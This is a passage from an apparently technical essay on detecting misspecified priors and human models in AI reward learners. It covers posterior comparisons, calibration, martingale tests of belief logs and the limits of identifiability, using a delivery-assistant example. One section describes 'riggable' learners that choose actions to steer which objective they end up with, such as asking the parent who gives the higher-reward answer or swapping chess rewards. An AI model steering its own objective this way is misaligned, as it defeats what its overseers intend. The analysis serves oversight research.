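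Details that the count leaves out, such as the order of the messages, could in principle show that the human model is wrong. Suppose an owner says "cost" for five mornings and "speed" for the next five. If she had one fixed wish, all 252 possible orders of those messages would be equally likely, and only two of them contain a single switch. The probability of such an order is below 1%, which suggests that she changed her mind and that the assumption of one fixed wish is wrong. But ten identical messages have only one possible order, so nothing is left to test the human model with. Bailey and Box had the same problem with a textbook example that reported only the average and spread of ten measurements. They could check the priors for both, and found no conflict, but they could not check whether the errors followed a normal distribution.

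A conflict may be obvious long before the data outweigh the prior. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior expects a success rate of about 20%, and ten trials produce nine successes. The tail probability of 0.000117 shows a clear conflict, yet the most probable rate after the update is only 39%, compared with 90% under a uniform prior. They suggest comparing the two estimates to decide whether the conflict matters in practice. By their formula, guaranteeing that the prior shifts the estimate by no more than five percentage points would take 437 trials. The assistant with a prior of 0.01 recovers much faster because it has only two hypotheses, which make very different predictions.

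Some wrong priors will never cause a conflict with a single owner's data. In Evans and Moshonov's example of repeated measurements, the tail probability settles above zero as data accumulate, at a value that depends on how far out in the prior the truth lies. A prior of 0.3 for low cost means three owners in ten should want low cost, so an owner who does want it can't look very unusual, however many messages she sends. If the correct figure is 0.9, the mistake will show only in the records of many owners.

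Evans and Moshonov write that looking for prior-data conflict makes sense only after the sampling model has passed its own checks. This requirement is the method's main weakness, because a reward learner's sampling model is often the part in doubt.

### Comparing two posteriors

Liu and colleagues look for a wrong model by fitting it in two ways and comparing the results. Both ways choose a distribution Q over the possible values of θ, and both charge a penalty, written KL, for moving Q away from the prior. The ordinary posterior minimises

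−Σᵢ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

and the alternative, called a predictively oriented posterior, minimises

−Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

The formulas differ only in whether the logarithm comes before or after the averaging. In the ordinary version, each θ must account for all the data alone, so with enough data Q concentrates on the single least bad value. The alternative scores the average prediction, so different values of θ can account for different observations. Both versions should end up making the same predictions if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the alternative usually keeps a mixture of values and makes less confident predictions.

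Suppose an owner says "cost" on 50 of 100 mornings, but the assistant's hypotheses allow only a rate of 0.9 or, if she wants speed, 0.2. The ordinary posterior becomes practically certain that she wants speed and predicts "cost" on 20% of mornings. The predictively oriented posterior keeps both hypotheses and predicts "cost" on about half of mornings. The gap between these two predictions would show that the model is wrong.

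Liu and colleagues decide how large a gap is suspicious by simulating new data from the fitted model and computing both posteriors again. They repeat this to see how far apart the posteriors fall when the model is right. They compute each posterior with variational gradient descent, which moves a set of candidate values of θ step by step towards the target distribution. Switching between the two posteriors takes a one-line code change. In three simulated regression problems, the gap was far outside the normal range when the model was wrong. Errors were easier to detect with more data and harder to detect with more parameters.

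They also tried the method on simulated seismic data, where 16 sensors time the waves passing between them and the model reconstructs the wave speed in 441 grid cells. When the sensor positions in the model were wrong, the two posteriors disagreed, and the ordinary one was overconfident near the sensors. They compared the posteriors by eye because the formal test would have taken too much computing. The theory behind the test covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and the method does not identify which part of the model is wrong.

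This method also fails on ten identical messages, because a mixture of hypotheses helps only when the observations support different conclusions. Both posteriors put the probability of low cost at about 0.58 with the original figures and about 0.20 with the figure of 0.95.

### Monitoring predictions as they are made

A learner that receives its evidence over time can record each prediction before the answer arrives. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) did this in *Active Inference with People*, which reports two online experiments in which a program chose trivia questions for 200 people. Before each answer, the program stored the probability that the person would get the question right. Halfway through, the researchers sorted these probabilities into eight equal bins and plotted the average prediction in each bin against the share of correct answers, a plot called a reliability diagram.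 If the model is working, people should get about 20% of the questions right in a bin where the average prediction is 20%.

The predictions matched the results well in the experiment that measured people's knowledge, though they were slightly too cautious. They were a little worse in the experiment on finding questions that separate people with and without a college education. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may come from unsuitable priors or from an oversimplified assumption about how the two groups are related, but the diagram can't show which.

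The assistant with a prior of 0.01 gives the first three "cost" messages probabilities of 0.21, 0.23 and 0.32. By the fifth it predicts "cost" with a probability of 0.76, and by the tenth with 0.90. Most of the evidence of a bad prior comes from the first few mornings, so a monitor that started in the second week would find nothing wrong.

A model can also predict what people say accurately while being badly wrong about what they want. Suppose nine in ten owners really want low cost, and owners who want speed say "cost" only one time in ten. The assistant keeps its original figures, so it is wrong about both. It still predicts that 83% of owners will say "cost" in their first message, close to the true 82%, because its errors almost cancel. Yet it believes that 70% of owners want speed when only 10% do. Operators can detect the errors from second messages, but only if they group owners by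 what they said first.

| First message | Predicted share saying "cost" next | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cost" | 83% | 89% |
| "Speed" | 82% | 50% |
| Either | 83% | 82% |

A reliability diagram with eight bins would put all these predictions in the same bin and show an almost perfect match. Monitoring therefore needs comparisons chosen to detect a particular error, as Bailey and Box recommended for their checks. It could also test how the learner's beliefs change over time instead of testing its predictions about people.

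### Choices, corrections and reactions

More messages of the same kind will not correct an assistant that assumes people say "cost" regardless of what they want. The assistant can, however, use its own model to find that other evidence would be more informative. Gautheron and colleagues choose each question by its expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty. With the assistant's original figures, asking the owner "cost or speed?" has an expected gain of about 0.012 bits, out of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty it starts with. If an owner who books a delivery herself picks the kind she wants nine times in ten, watching her book one would have an expected gain of about 0.46 bits, nearly forty times as much. This calculation also depends on the model, and Gautheron and colleagues warn that a badly wrong model may lead a program to collect the wrong data.

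The owner's choices can correct the belief of even the assistant with the figure of 0.95. After ten "cost" messages, its belief in low cost is 0.20. If the owner then books the van herself, the belief rises to 0.69, and a second van raises it to 0.95. But under the assistant's model, two vans in a row had a probability of 0.17, which is too high to suggest that the model is wrong. The assistant now has the right belief about this owner but still has the wrong model of how owners talk.

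To test that model, the operators need to compare what owners say with what they choose, across many owners. They could take twenty owners who almost always book the courier for themselves and count how many still say "cost". The assistant's model predicts nineteen. If only two do, the figure of 0.95 cannot be right. This test works because the owners' choices are separate evidence of what they want, which doesn't depend on the assumption being tested.

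Corrections are useful for a similar reason. An owner who cancels the courier and books the van has seen what the assistant was about to do and taken some trouble to change it, so her correction is less likely than a routine message to come from habit. It can also be evidence of a preference outside the hypothesis space, as the choice of a padded crate was.

Reactions to outcomes are harder to use. If the owner complains about the courier's bill, the assistant may treat the complaint as more of the same talk, since someone who says "cost" out of habit may also grumble about prices out of habit. What she does after the bill arrives, such as paying it without comment or closing her account, is better evidence. An assistant that always books the courier also never sees how anyone reacts to the van. To find out, it would have to send the van on some mornings when it believes the van is the worse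 option, and accept the worse result if it is right.

Each of these sources needs its own model of the human. The operators can shuffle the options on the order form to find out whether owners book whatever comes first. They have no equally simple way to test the effect of an owner's habits of speech.

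## Do predictable belief updates reveal a wrong prior?

Operators can test a learner's beliefs as well as its predictions about people. They need a log of the probability it gave each hypothesis before and after each piece of evidence, but they don't need to know what the evidence was. If the delivery assistant's belief that owners want low cost keeps falling from task to task, that suggests the belief was too high to begin with.

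### The martingale property

Before the data D arrive, a Bayesian learner doesn't know what its posterior for a reward function R will be. It can, however, work out the average posterior over all the data it considers possible:

E[P(R | D)] = Σ P(D) × P(R | D) = Σ P(R and D) = P(R)

The last step adds up the probabilities of every way R can turn out to be true, which gives the prior again. This is a case of the law of total expectation. A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, so a Bayesian's beliefs are a martingale. Another name for this property is conservation of expected evidence.

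With its original figures, the assistant expects to hear "cost" with probability 0.83 and "speed" with probability 0.17. Hearing "cost" would raise its belief in low cost from 0.3 to 0.325, and hearing "speed" would lower it to 0.176. The rise is smaller but more likely than the fall, and the two cancel out on average because 0.83 × 0.325 + 0.17 × 0.176 ≈ 0.3.

A Bayesian learner therefore cannot expect its beliefs to drift away from the specification. If the assistant expected its belief in low cost to average 0.2 next week, that belief should already be 0.2 today. Asking the assistant to forecast its own beliefs will never reveal a drift, because it would calculate the forecast from its own prior and human model, and the identity above holds for any prior and human model, however wrong. A test needs a record of actual updates, because real owners supplied the evidence behind them.

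A long run of updates in one direction doesn't by itself break the rule. The assistant with the figure of 0.95 lowered its belief in low cost from 0.3 to 0.20 over ten "cost" messages. Before each message, it also saw a small chance of hearing "speed", which would have raised that belief sharply. This possible large rise offset the likely small fall, so the expected change was zero.

The rule also applies only to beliefs about something fixed. An assistant that knows owners care more about speed in December can correctly predict that its belief about "what my owner wants this week" will change, but its belief about what she wanted on 1 October should not change predictably.

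### Movement and uncertainty

Economists have done much of the work on testing this property, because they often see people's beliefs without seeing the evidence behind them. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test from two measures of a sequence of beliefs π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on about a yes-or-no question. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a belief of one half and 0 at certainty, and uncertainty reduction is how far this has fallen. For a single update,

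movement − uncertainty reduction = (2πₜ − 1) × (πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

The first bracket is known before the update. The second has an expected value of zero by the martingale property, so the product also has an expected value of zero. Over any number of updates, a Bayesian's expected movement therefore equals the expected uncertainty reduction. Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably not updating correctly.

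Suppose someone watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and reports the probability that both are heads. She starts at 1/4. If the first coin is heads, she moves to 1/2 and then to either 1 or 0, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first coin is tails, she moves to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

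Even one sequence of beliefs can be suspicious if it moves too much. If a belief starts at 1/2 and ends in certainty, its expected movement is 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper lowers this cutoff to 2.69 by also limiting the variance, and estimates numerically that the true cutoff is about 1.31.

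There is no matching cutoff for too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. Each day without one raises an observer's belief in his victory very slightly, so if he wins, the total movement is tiny and always upward, yet the observer may still be perfectly Bayesian. The assistant that never hears "speed" is in much the same position, so its steady fall from 0.3 to 0.20 does not prove on its own that its prior is wrong.

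With many sequences, the test averages the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over all the updates and checks whether that average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 forecasters who gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty reduction justified. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same excess in the second half, so it seems to be a stable trait. The probabilities from a baseball website's algorithm for predicting game winners moved about 7% too little, which the researchers could establish without knowing how the algorithm worked.

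### The drift that this test misses

The movement test is poorly suited to a reward learner that drifts away from its specification. The factor (2πₜ − 1) is zero when the belief is 1/2, so an update from 1/2 in either direction contributes nothing. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a data set in which every belief moves from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass the test, although it violates the martingale property. If a belief falls from 1/2 in several steps, the later steps count, but as too little movement, which looks like stubbornness.

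The simplest alternative is to test whether the average change in belief is zero. Augenblick and Rabin compared the two tests on simulated people who should have started with a belief of 1/2. The table gives the chance that each test detected a problem in 100 sequences of beliefs.

| What was wrong | Movement test | Average-change test |
|---|---|---|
| Gave new evidence too little weight | 63% | 8% |
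| Gave new evidence too much weight | 62% | 3% |
| Partly forgot earlier beliefs | 70% | 3% |
| Exaggerated earlier beliefs | 100% | 10% |
| Started at 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 6% | 52% |

Both tests were set to a false alarm rate of about 5%, so the movement test did no better than chance at catching the wrong prior. The average-change test caught it 11% of the time with 10 sequences, 20% with 30 and 52% with 100. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that missing a bad prior may be an advantage for researchers who want to study flawed reasoning, but the operators of a reward learner want to find the bad prior.

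### Forty tasks

Suppose the delivery assistant starts each of 40 tasks, for 40 different owners who asked for low cost, with a belief of 0.5 that the owner really wants it. By the end of a task, this belief has changed by −0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the average is 0.25 / √40, or about 0.04, so

z = −0.10 / 0.04 ≈ −2.5

If the assistant's model were right, an average this far from zero would occur only about 1% of the time. The movement test detects no discrepancy when applied to the beliefs at the start and end of each task, because every task starts at 0.5. With that starting point, movement and uncertainty reduction both equal the squared change, which is about 0.07 on average.

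The calculation assumes that the 40 tasks are independent evidence. If a port strike that week made everyone want faster delivery, all 40 beliefs may have fallen for the same reason, and the operators would then have seen one surprise instead of 40. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating forecasts about the same event as related.

The operators must also include every task. The assistant overrides the owner when its belief has fallen, so looking only at tasks that ended in an override would show a large average fall in belief even if the assistant were working perfectly. The operators can still group tasks by anything known before the update, because a Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero whatever has happened so far.

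As with predictions, grouping can make a large difference. Take again the case in which nine in ten owners want low cost and owners who want speed say "cost" only one time in ten. If an assistant has a prior of 0.3 and a correct human model, its average belief would rise to 0.66 after one message, which is easy to detect. But with the original figures, where the prior and human model are both wrong, the average would only fall from 0.3 to 0.2985, and detecting that change would take about 5,900 owners. Among owners whose first message was "speed", though, the second message lowers this assistant's average belief from 0.176 to 0.146, and about ten such owners would be enough to reveal a problem.

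### Which way the drift points

A learner can show a significant drift away from the specification without drifting away from the truth. Suppose that in each of the 40 tasks the only evidence is whether the owner opens the delivery-tracking page. The assistant assumes that owners who want speed open it 77% of the time and owners who want low cost 23% of the time. If the owner opens the page, the assistant's belief that the owner wants low cost falls from 0.5 to 0.23, and if the owner doesn't, it rises to 0.77. The assistant expects half of owners to open the page, but about 69% do, so this belief changes by an average of −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

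At least two explanations would produce the same log of beliefs. The human model may be right that 85% of these owners want speed, in which case the prior was based too heavily on what they said, and the assistant is learning what they want. Or the prior may be right, but the tracking page also shows the bill, so 61% of owners who want low cost open it too, and the assistant wrongly infers that they want speed.

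If only the prior is wrong, beliefs move on average towards the correct prior. So a learner whose prior gives the specification too little credit, but whose human model is sound, will on average drift towards the specification. If a learner drifts away from it instead, either the prior gave the specification too much credit or something else is wrong, such as the human model or the updating. Operators can't tell which from the average change, but they can rule out that the only error was a prior that gave the specification too little credit.

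### Learners that do not follow Bayes' rule

So far the assistant has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but a language model that reads instructions and reasons in words may not. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debate forum and acceptance decisions for academic papers. A second model read each model's reasoning and rated its belief, from 0 to 1, at the beginning and at the end. The researchers then fitted a line,

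change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

where M is the Martingale Score. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it across models, subjects and prompts, and higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

The score would miss the drift in the delivery example because it uses only the slope of the line. If every belief fell by 0.10, M would be zero and the whole fall would appear in the constant. Anyone who uses this method to look for departures from a specification should also report the average change.

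In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose chemistry and biology experiments over several rounds, and measured the slope and excess movement. The models overreacted to new data at every step, most strongly at the first, which is nearly the opposite of entrenchment. Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment where models had rich background knowledge and no new data, whereas the models they tested received new results in every round.

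They also corrected for errors in measuring beliefs. If a rating of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction even if the model is perfectly rational. The overreaction remained after the correction. Random errors also inflate the movement statistic, but they do not bias the average change, because errors in either direction cancel out. A rating model that consistently overrates the confidence expressed in one side's arguments could still bias the average change.

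*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that when a learner's model is wrong, some non-Bayesian ways of updating can do better than Bayes' rule, so departing from the rule isn't always a fault.

### Beliefs that always rise

The ordinary martingale test quietly assumes that the learner is right about how often each kind of evidence will appear. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asked what remains testable without that assumption. In his setting, an analyst sees many people's beliefs before and after they receive some information, but not the information or what they expected it to be. Molavi proved that the beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant c such that, for every event E,

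average posterior probability of E ≤ c × prior probability of E

With a finite number of possibilities, Bayes' rule forbids only giving nonzero probability to a possibility that the prior had ruled out. If the prior gives every possibility nonzero probability, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with the rule.

His example is a person who starts with a belief of 0.5. A quarter of the time her belief rises to 0.8, and the rest of the time it rises to 1. Her average belief afterwards is 0.95, which seems to violate Bayes' rule, but she may have expected a third kind of signal that never comes. Suppose she thought she would end at 0.8 with probability 1/4, at 1 with probability 1/4, and at 0.1 with probability 1/2. Her expected belief was then 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. She updates correctly but is wrong about how likely each signal is. The assistant that keeps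 expecting the word "speed" makes the same kind of mistake.

Earlier researchers derived stricter tests, but Molavi shows that these depend on extra assumptions. If people are right about how often each signal occurs, their average posterior must equal the prior. If they are right only about which signals can occur, some posteriors must lie above the prior and some below it, unless every posterior equals the prior. Either assumption would rule out beliefs that always rise. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) adds that many updating rules that seem non-Bayesian cannot be distinguished from Bayesian updating with a wrong model.

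A failed martingale test therefore means that the learner has a wrong model or does not update by Bayes' rule, and the beliefs alone are not enough to tell which. People who run a reward learner often know more than Molavi's analyst, and Molavi notes that his negative result no longer holds if the analyst can find out what people believe about the source of their data. If programmers wrote the prior and the human model explicitly, they can recalculate each posterior from the logged evidence. If the results match the logged posteriors, the updating is sound and the fault must be in the model. This check is much harder for a language model with no written prior.

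Passing the test is even weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant reads a badly written manual on its first day, and its belief that owners want low cost drops from 0.9 to 0.3. It treats everything owners say afterwards as habit, so its belief stays at 0.3. A log that starts on the second day shows no movement, no uncertainty reduction and no drift, so the assistant passes every test in this section. Even a log that includes the first day isn't very suspicious, because a Bayesian's belief can fall that far with a probability of up to one in seven.

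Augenblick and Rabin added the real outcome to the end of each forecaster's record, so the record of anyone who had settled on the wrong answer ended with a large correction. This can't be done for the assistant, because nobody can add the owner's true wishes to the end of its log.

### Learners that can steer what they learn

A learner that chooses actions can influence what evidence it receives. This is harmless if the evidence only reveals a fact already settled. But in some designs the evidence determines what the learner's objective will be, so the learner may have a reason to influence the evidence.

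*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Whichever parent the child asks decides the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, so a child who wants a high reward would rather hear "banker".

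| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Name |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the learner's expected final reward function is the same whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and colleagues show that these expectations then form a martingale. A riggable process has no such guarantee, so it is an exception to the rule that a learner can't predict which way its expectations will change. For example, a child who knows what each parent will say can predict exactly which goal it will end up with, because it can choose which parent to ask.

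Suppose the delivery assistant's programmers told it that the owner wants whatever she last answered. She says "speed" during the morning rush and "cost" when she does her accounts in the evening. If the assistant can score higher on speed, it will ask her in the morning. A Bayesian assistant with a sound model of her would predict that she says "speed" every morning regardless of what she wants, so it would learn nothing from asking then.

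A riggable learner can make a choice that every reward function it might learn rates as worse. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her and scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though both reward functions rate asking the father as the better choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner that maximises its expected score never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. But for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the learner to make such a choice.

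They also simulated the example on a small grid, where a robot could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. When the robot already knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. Without an answer, it stayed evenly split between the two goals, so it took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the correct reward function.

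An unriggable process can still go wrong in a way that a test of average beliefs would miss. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays as black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the average belief doesn't change. But the agent is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

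As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the objective to something the learner's actions cannot affect. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own. It gains nothing from doing so if it is told instead to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. In the grid experiments, robots that learned from this kind of counterfactual went straight to the right goal when they already knew what the mother would say.

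The operators of the delivery assistant could check for steering by randomizing when it asks its question. If the assistant's prior and human model are right, its average belief should be the same after a morning question as after an evening one. A large gap would suggest that the answer depends on when the question is asked, or that the assistant misreads answers at one of those times.

To rule out steering altogether, designers need an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to get a great deal right in advance.

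## Can the data show which assumption is wrong?

When one of these checks fails, the people running the learner still have to decide whether to repair the prior, the human model or the hypothesis space. More data will help them decide only if the competing explanations predict different data. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and much of what a reward learner tries to infer is not identifiable.

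### Many rewards for one behaviour

The problem arises even with a perfectly rational person and unlimited observations. In 2000, in one of the first papers on IRL, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed strategy optimal, and in general there are many. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives every action the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, including the person's, as Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

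Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nothing about which policies a person prefers. Potential shaping is a less obvious change of the same kind:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount rate, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In effect, the person receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves.

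Suppose an owner can send a parcel straight to the customer or through a depot. Her discount rate is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Setting Φ to −200 at the depot and 0 everywhere else turns function A into function B below.

| Reward function | Straight to customer | Reaching the depot | Depot to customer | Value of the depot route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
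| B | 3 | −180 | 205 | −180 + 0.9 × 205 = 4.5 |

An owner with function A doesn't mind the depot, while an owner with function B hates sending goods there and is delighted when they leave. Yet both make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no record of their bookings could show which function an owner has. If the discount rate is right, mistaking A for B does no harm, because the assistant makes the same deliveries either way. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and transfers of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

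### A second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much one person's behaviour leaves open. The person in their model is noisily rational, and the learner knows her environment, her discount rate, her β and the exact probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. For any function v of the states, the reward function

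R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

then produces exactly that behaviour. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and v(s) is the value to her of being in state s. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. Because the probabilities in each state sum to one, her behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

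This formula also limits what a check can find, because it gives a reward function for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the hypothesis space contains all reward functions, nothing a person does in one environment can contradict the model of her, even if that model is wrong.

A second environment can settle the matter, and so can a second person with the same reward function and a different discount rate. The condition is that the equation

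w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. The left side is a change to the reward function that would not show in the first environment, and the right side is one that would not show in the second. The condition therefore requires that no change, apart from adding a constant, is hidden in both. Cao and colleagues prove that under this condition either no reward function fits both sets of behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, two sets of behaviour supply 60 numbers to explain with 40, so the data can now contradict the model.

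In the depot example, suppose two owners have the same reward function. One has a discount rate of 0.9 and values the depot route at 1.5 more than the direct one. The other has a rate of 0.8 and values it at 1.0 more. Discounting affects only the final leg, so that leg must be worth the 0.5 difference in value divided by the 0.1 difference in rates, or 5, which rules out function B. But if the second owner's rate is actually 0.85, the final leg is worth 10, and the mistake can't be detected from the two owners' choices.

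*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same problem in a small simulated domain with two experts whose discount rates the learner did not know. Every pair of rates tested had a reward function that fitted, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. With all the experts in each domain, only the true rates allowed any reward function to fit, so enough variety can expose an error in the assumed discount rates. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for recovering a reward function from two or three experts. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating behaviour can still cause large errors in the estimated reward if the environments are too alike. With discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, misjudging the owners' preferences by 0.05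 would change the estimate for the final leg by 5.

According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the earlier formal studies all assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Someone who overweights the present, like the procrastinator that Steinhardt and Evans simulated, doesn't discount that way.

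### Wishes and decision procedures

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn wishes into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the learner has to infer that as well. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure, including any biases, that turns R into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

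Even so, every reward function remains possible, because the learner can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces π regardless. Take an owner who always books the cheap van for herself:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Rewards low cost | She wants low cost and chooses well |
| Ignores the reward function | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and books vans mechanically |
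| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
| Picks the worst option | Rewards high cost | She wants high cost and always gets it wrong |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment, so watching her in more environments can't show which pair is correct. Whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

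When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits on its reward function gives π, so a program slightly longer than that pair's can produce π. A few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward function and do this", turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs in the middle of the table, so each of them is almost as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so the pair that describes a person as the exact opposite of what she seems is about as simple as the original.

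Suppose a prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program length, and the two minus signs add three bits. The reversed pair then starts with an eighth of the original's probability. Because both pairs predict the same behaviour, the ratio stays one to eight after any amount of data.

The proof applies only to programming languages in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language excludes it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible account would have to quantify every bias and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the reversed pair is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

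In practice, designers don't rely on simplicity alone. The Boltzmann formula already excludes planners that ignore or reverse the reward function. It doesn't exclude a reward for doing exactly what the person does, because a rational person could have that reward. Excluding it takes a suitable prior or observations in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of these, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Their result supports Christiano's point that predicting a person perfectly does not reveal which of her actions are mistakes.

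They illustrate one possible source of such assumptions with a poker game. Alice holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may trust the odds and want the money, or she may trust Bob's confidence and want to flatter him by losing. These two reward functions are opposites, and her call fits both. Looking at how she decided could show which one she has. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above one half, she wanted the money. If she estimated it from Bob's manner and called because it was below one half, she wanted him to win. But an observer would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

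### Does a stated specification break the tie?

A written objective or an order doesn't supply the missing evidence, even though the owner is saying what she wants. Stating a goal is also behaviour, so each strange account of her bookings can be extended to her words.

Suppose the operators have many messages from thousands of owners, and each owner has one fixed wish. The records show two kinds of owner. Nine in ten say "cost" 90% of the time, and the rest say it 10% of the time. Two explanations fit:

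| Explanation | Share who want low cost | Say "cost" if they want low cost | Say "cost" if they want speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners mostly say what they want | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Owners mostly say the opposite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both sets of figures predict exactly the same messages, however many arrive. The delivery assistant's original figures (0.3, 0.9 and 0.8) match neither set, so they will fail a good enough check. But the operators can repair the assistant with either set. With the first, it would respond to the word "cost" by sending the van, and with the second, it would send the courier with even more confidence than before.

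The operators can decide between them by assuming that owners who want low cost are more likely to say "cost" than owners who want speed. They don't have to know how much more likely, because they can estimate the rates from the messages. A stated specification therefore adds information only when combined with an assumption about how people talk. The version of the assistant that gives speed-seeking owners a 0.95 chance of saying "cost" violates this assumption, which is why it moves further from what owners ask for when they repeat an instruction.

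Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's accounts of their values can settle the question, because trivial differences such as the order of questions can change those accounts. That is a good reason not to treat any single answer as final, but a weaker objection to the assumption above, which only requires that what people say leans in the right direction on average.

A human model that predicts people better does not necessarily lead to better inferences about what they want. Milli and Dragan found this when they compared literal and pedagogic models. Their participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and three colours of tile, each either safe or costing 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants were paid only for their own score, and others were also paid for the score of a learner who would see their route. The pedagogic model came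 from cognitive science and used the settings that best matched these demonstrations, yet the literal model led to better inferences. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference.

Milli and Dragan also proved which mistake is safer when the robot can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff they share, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then

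U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

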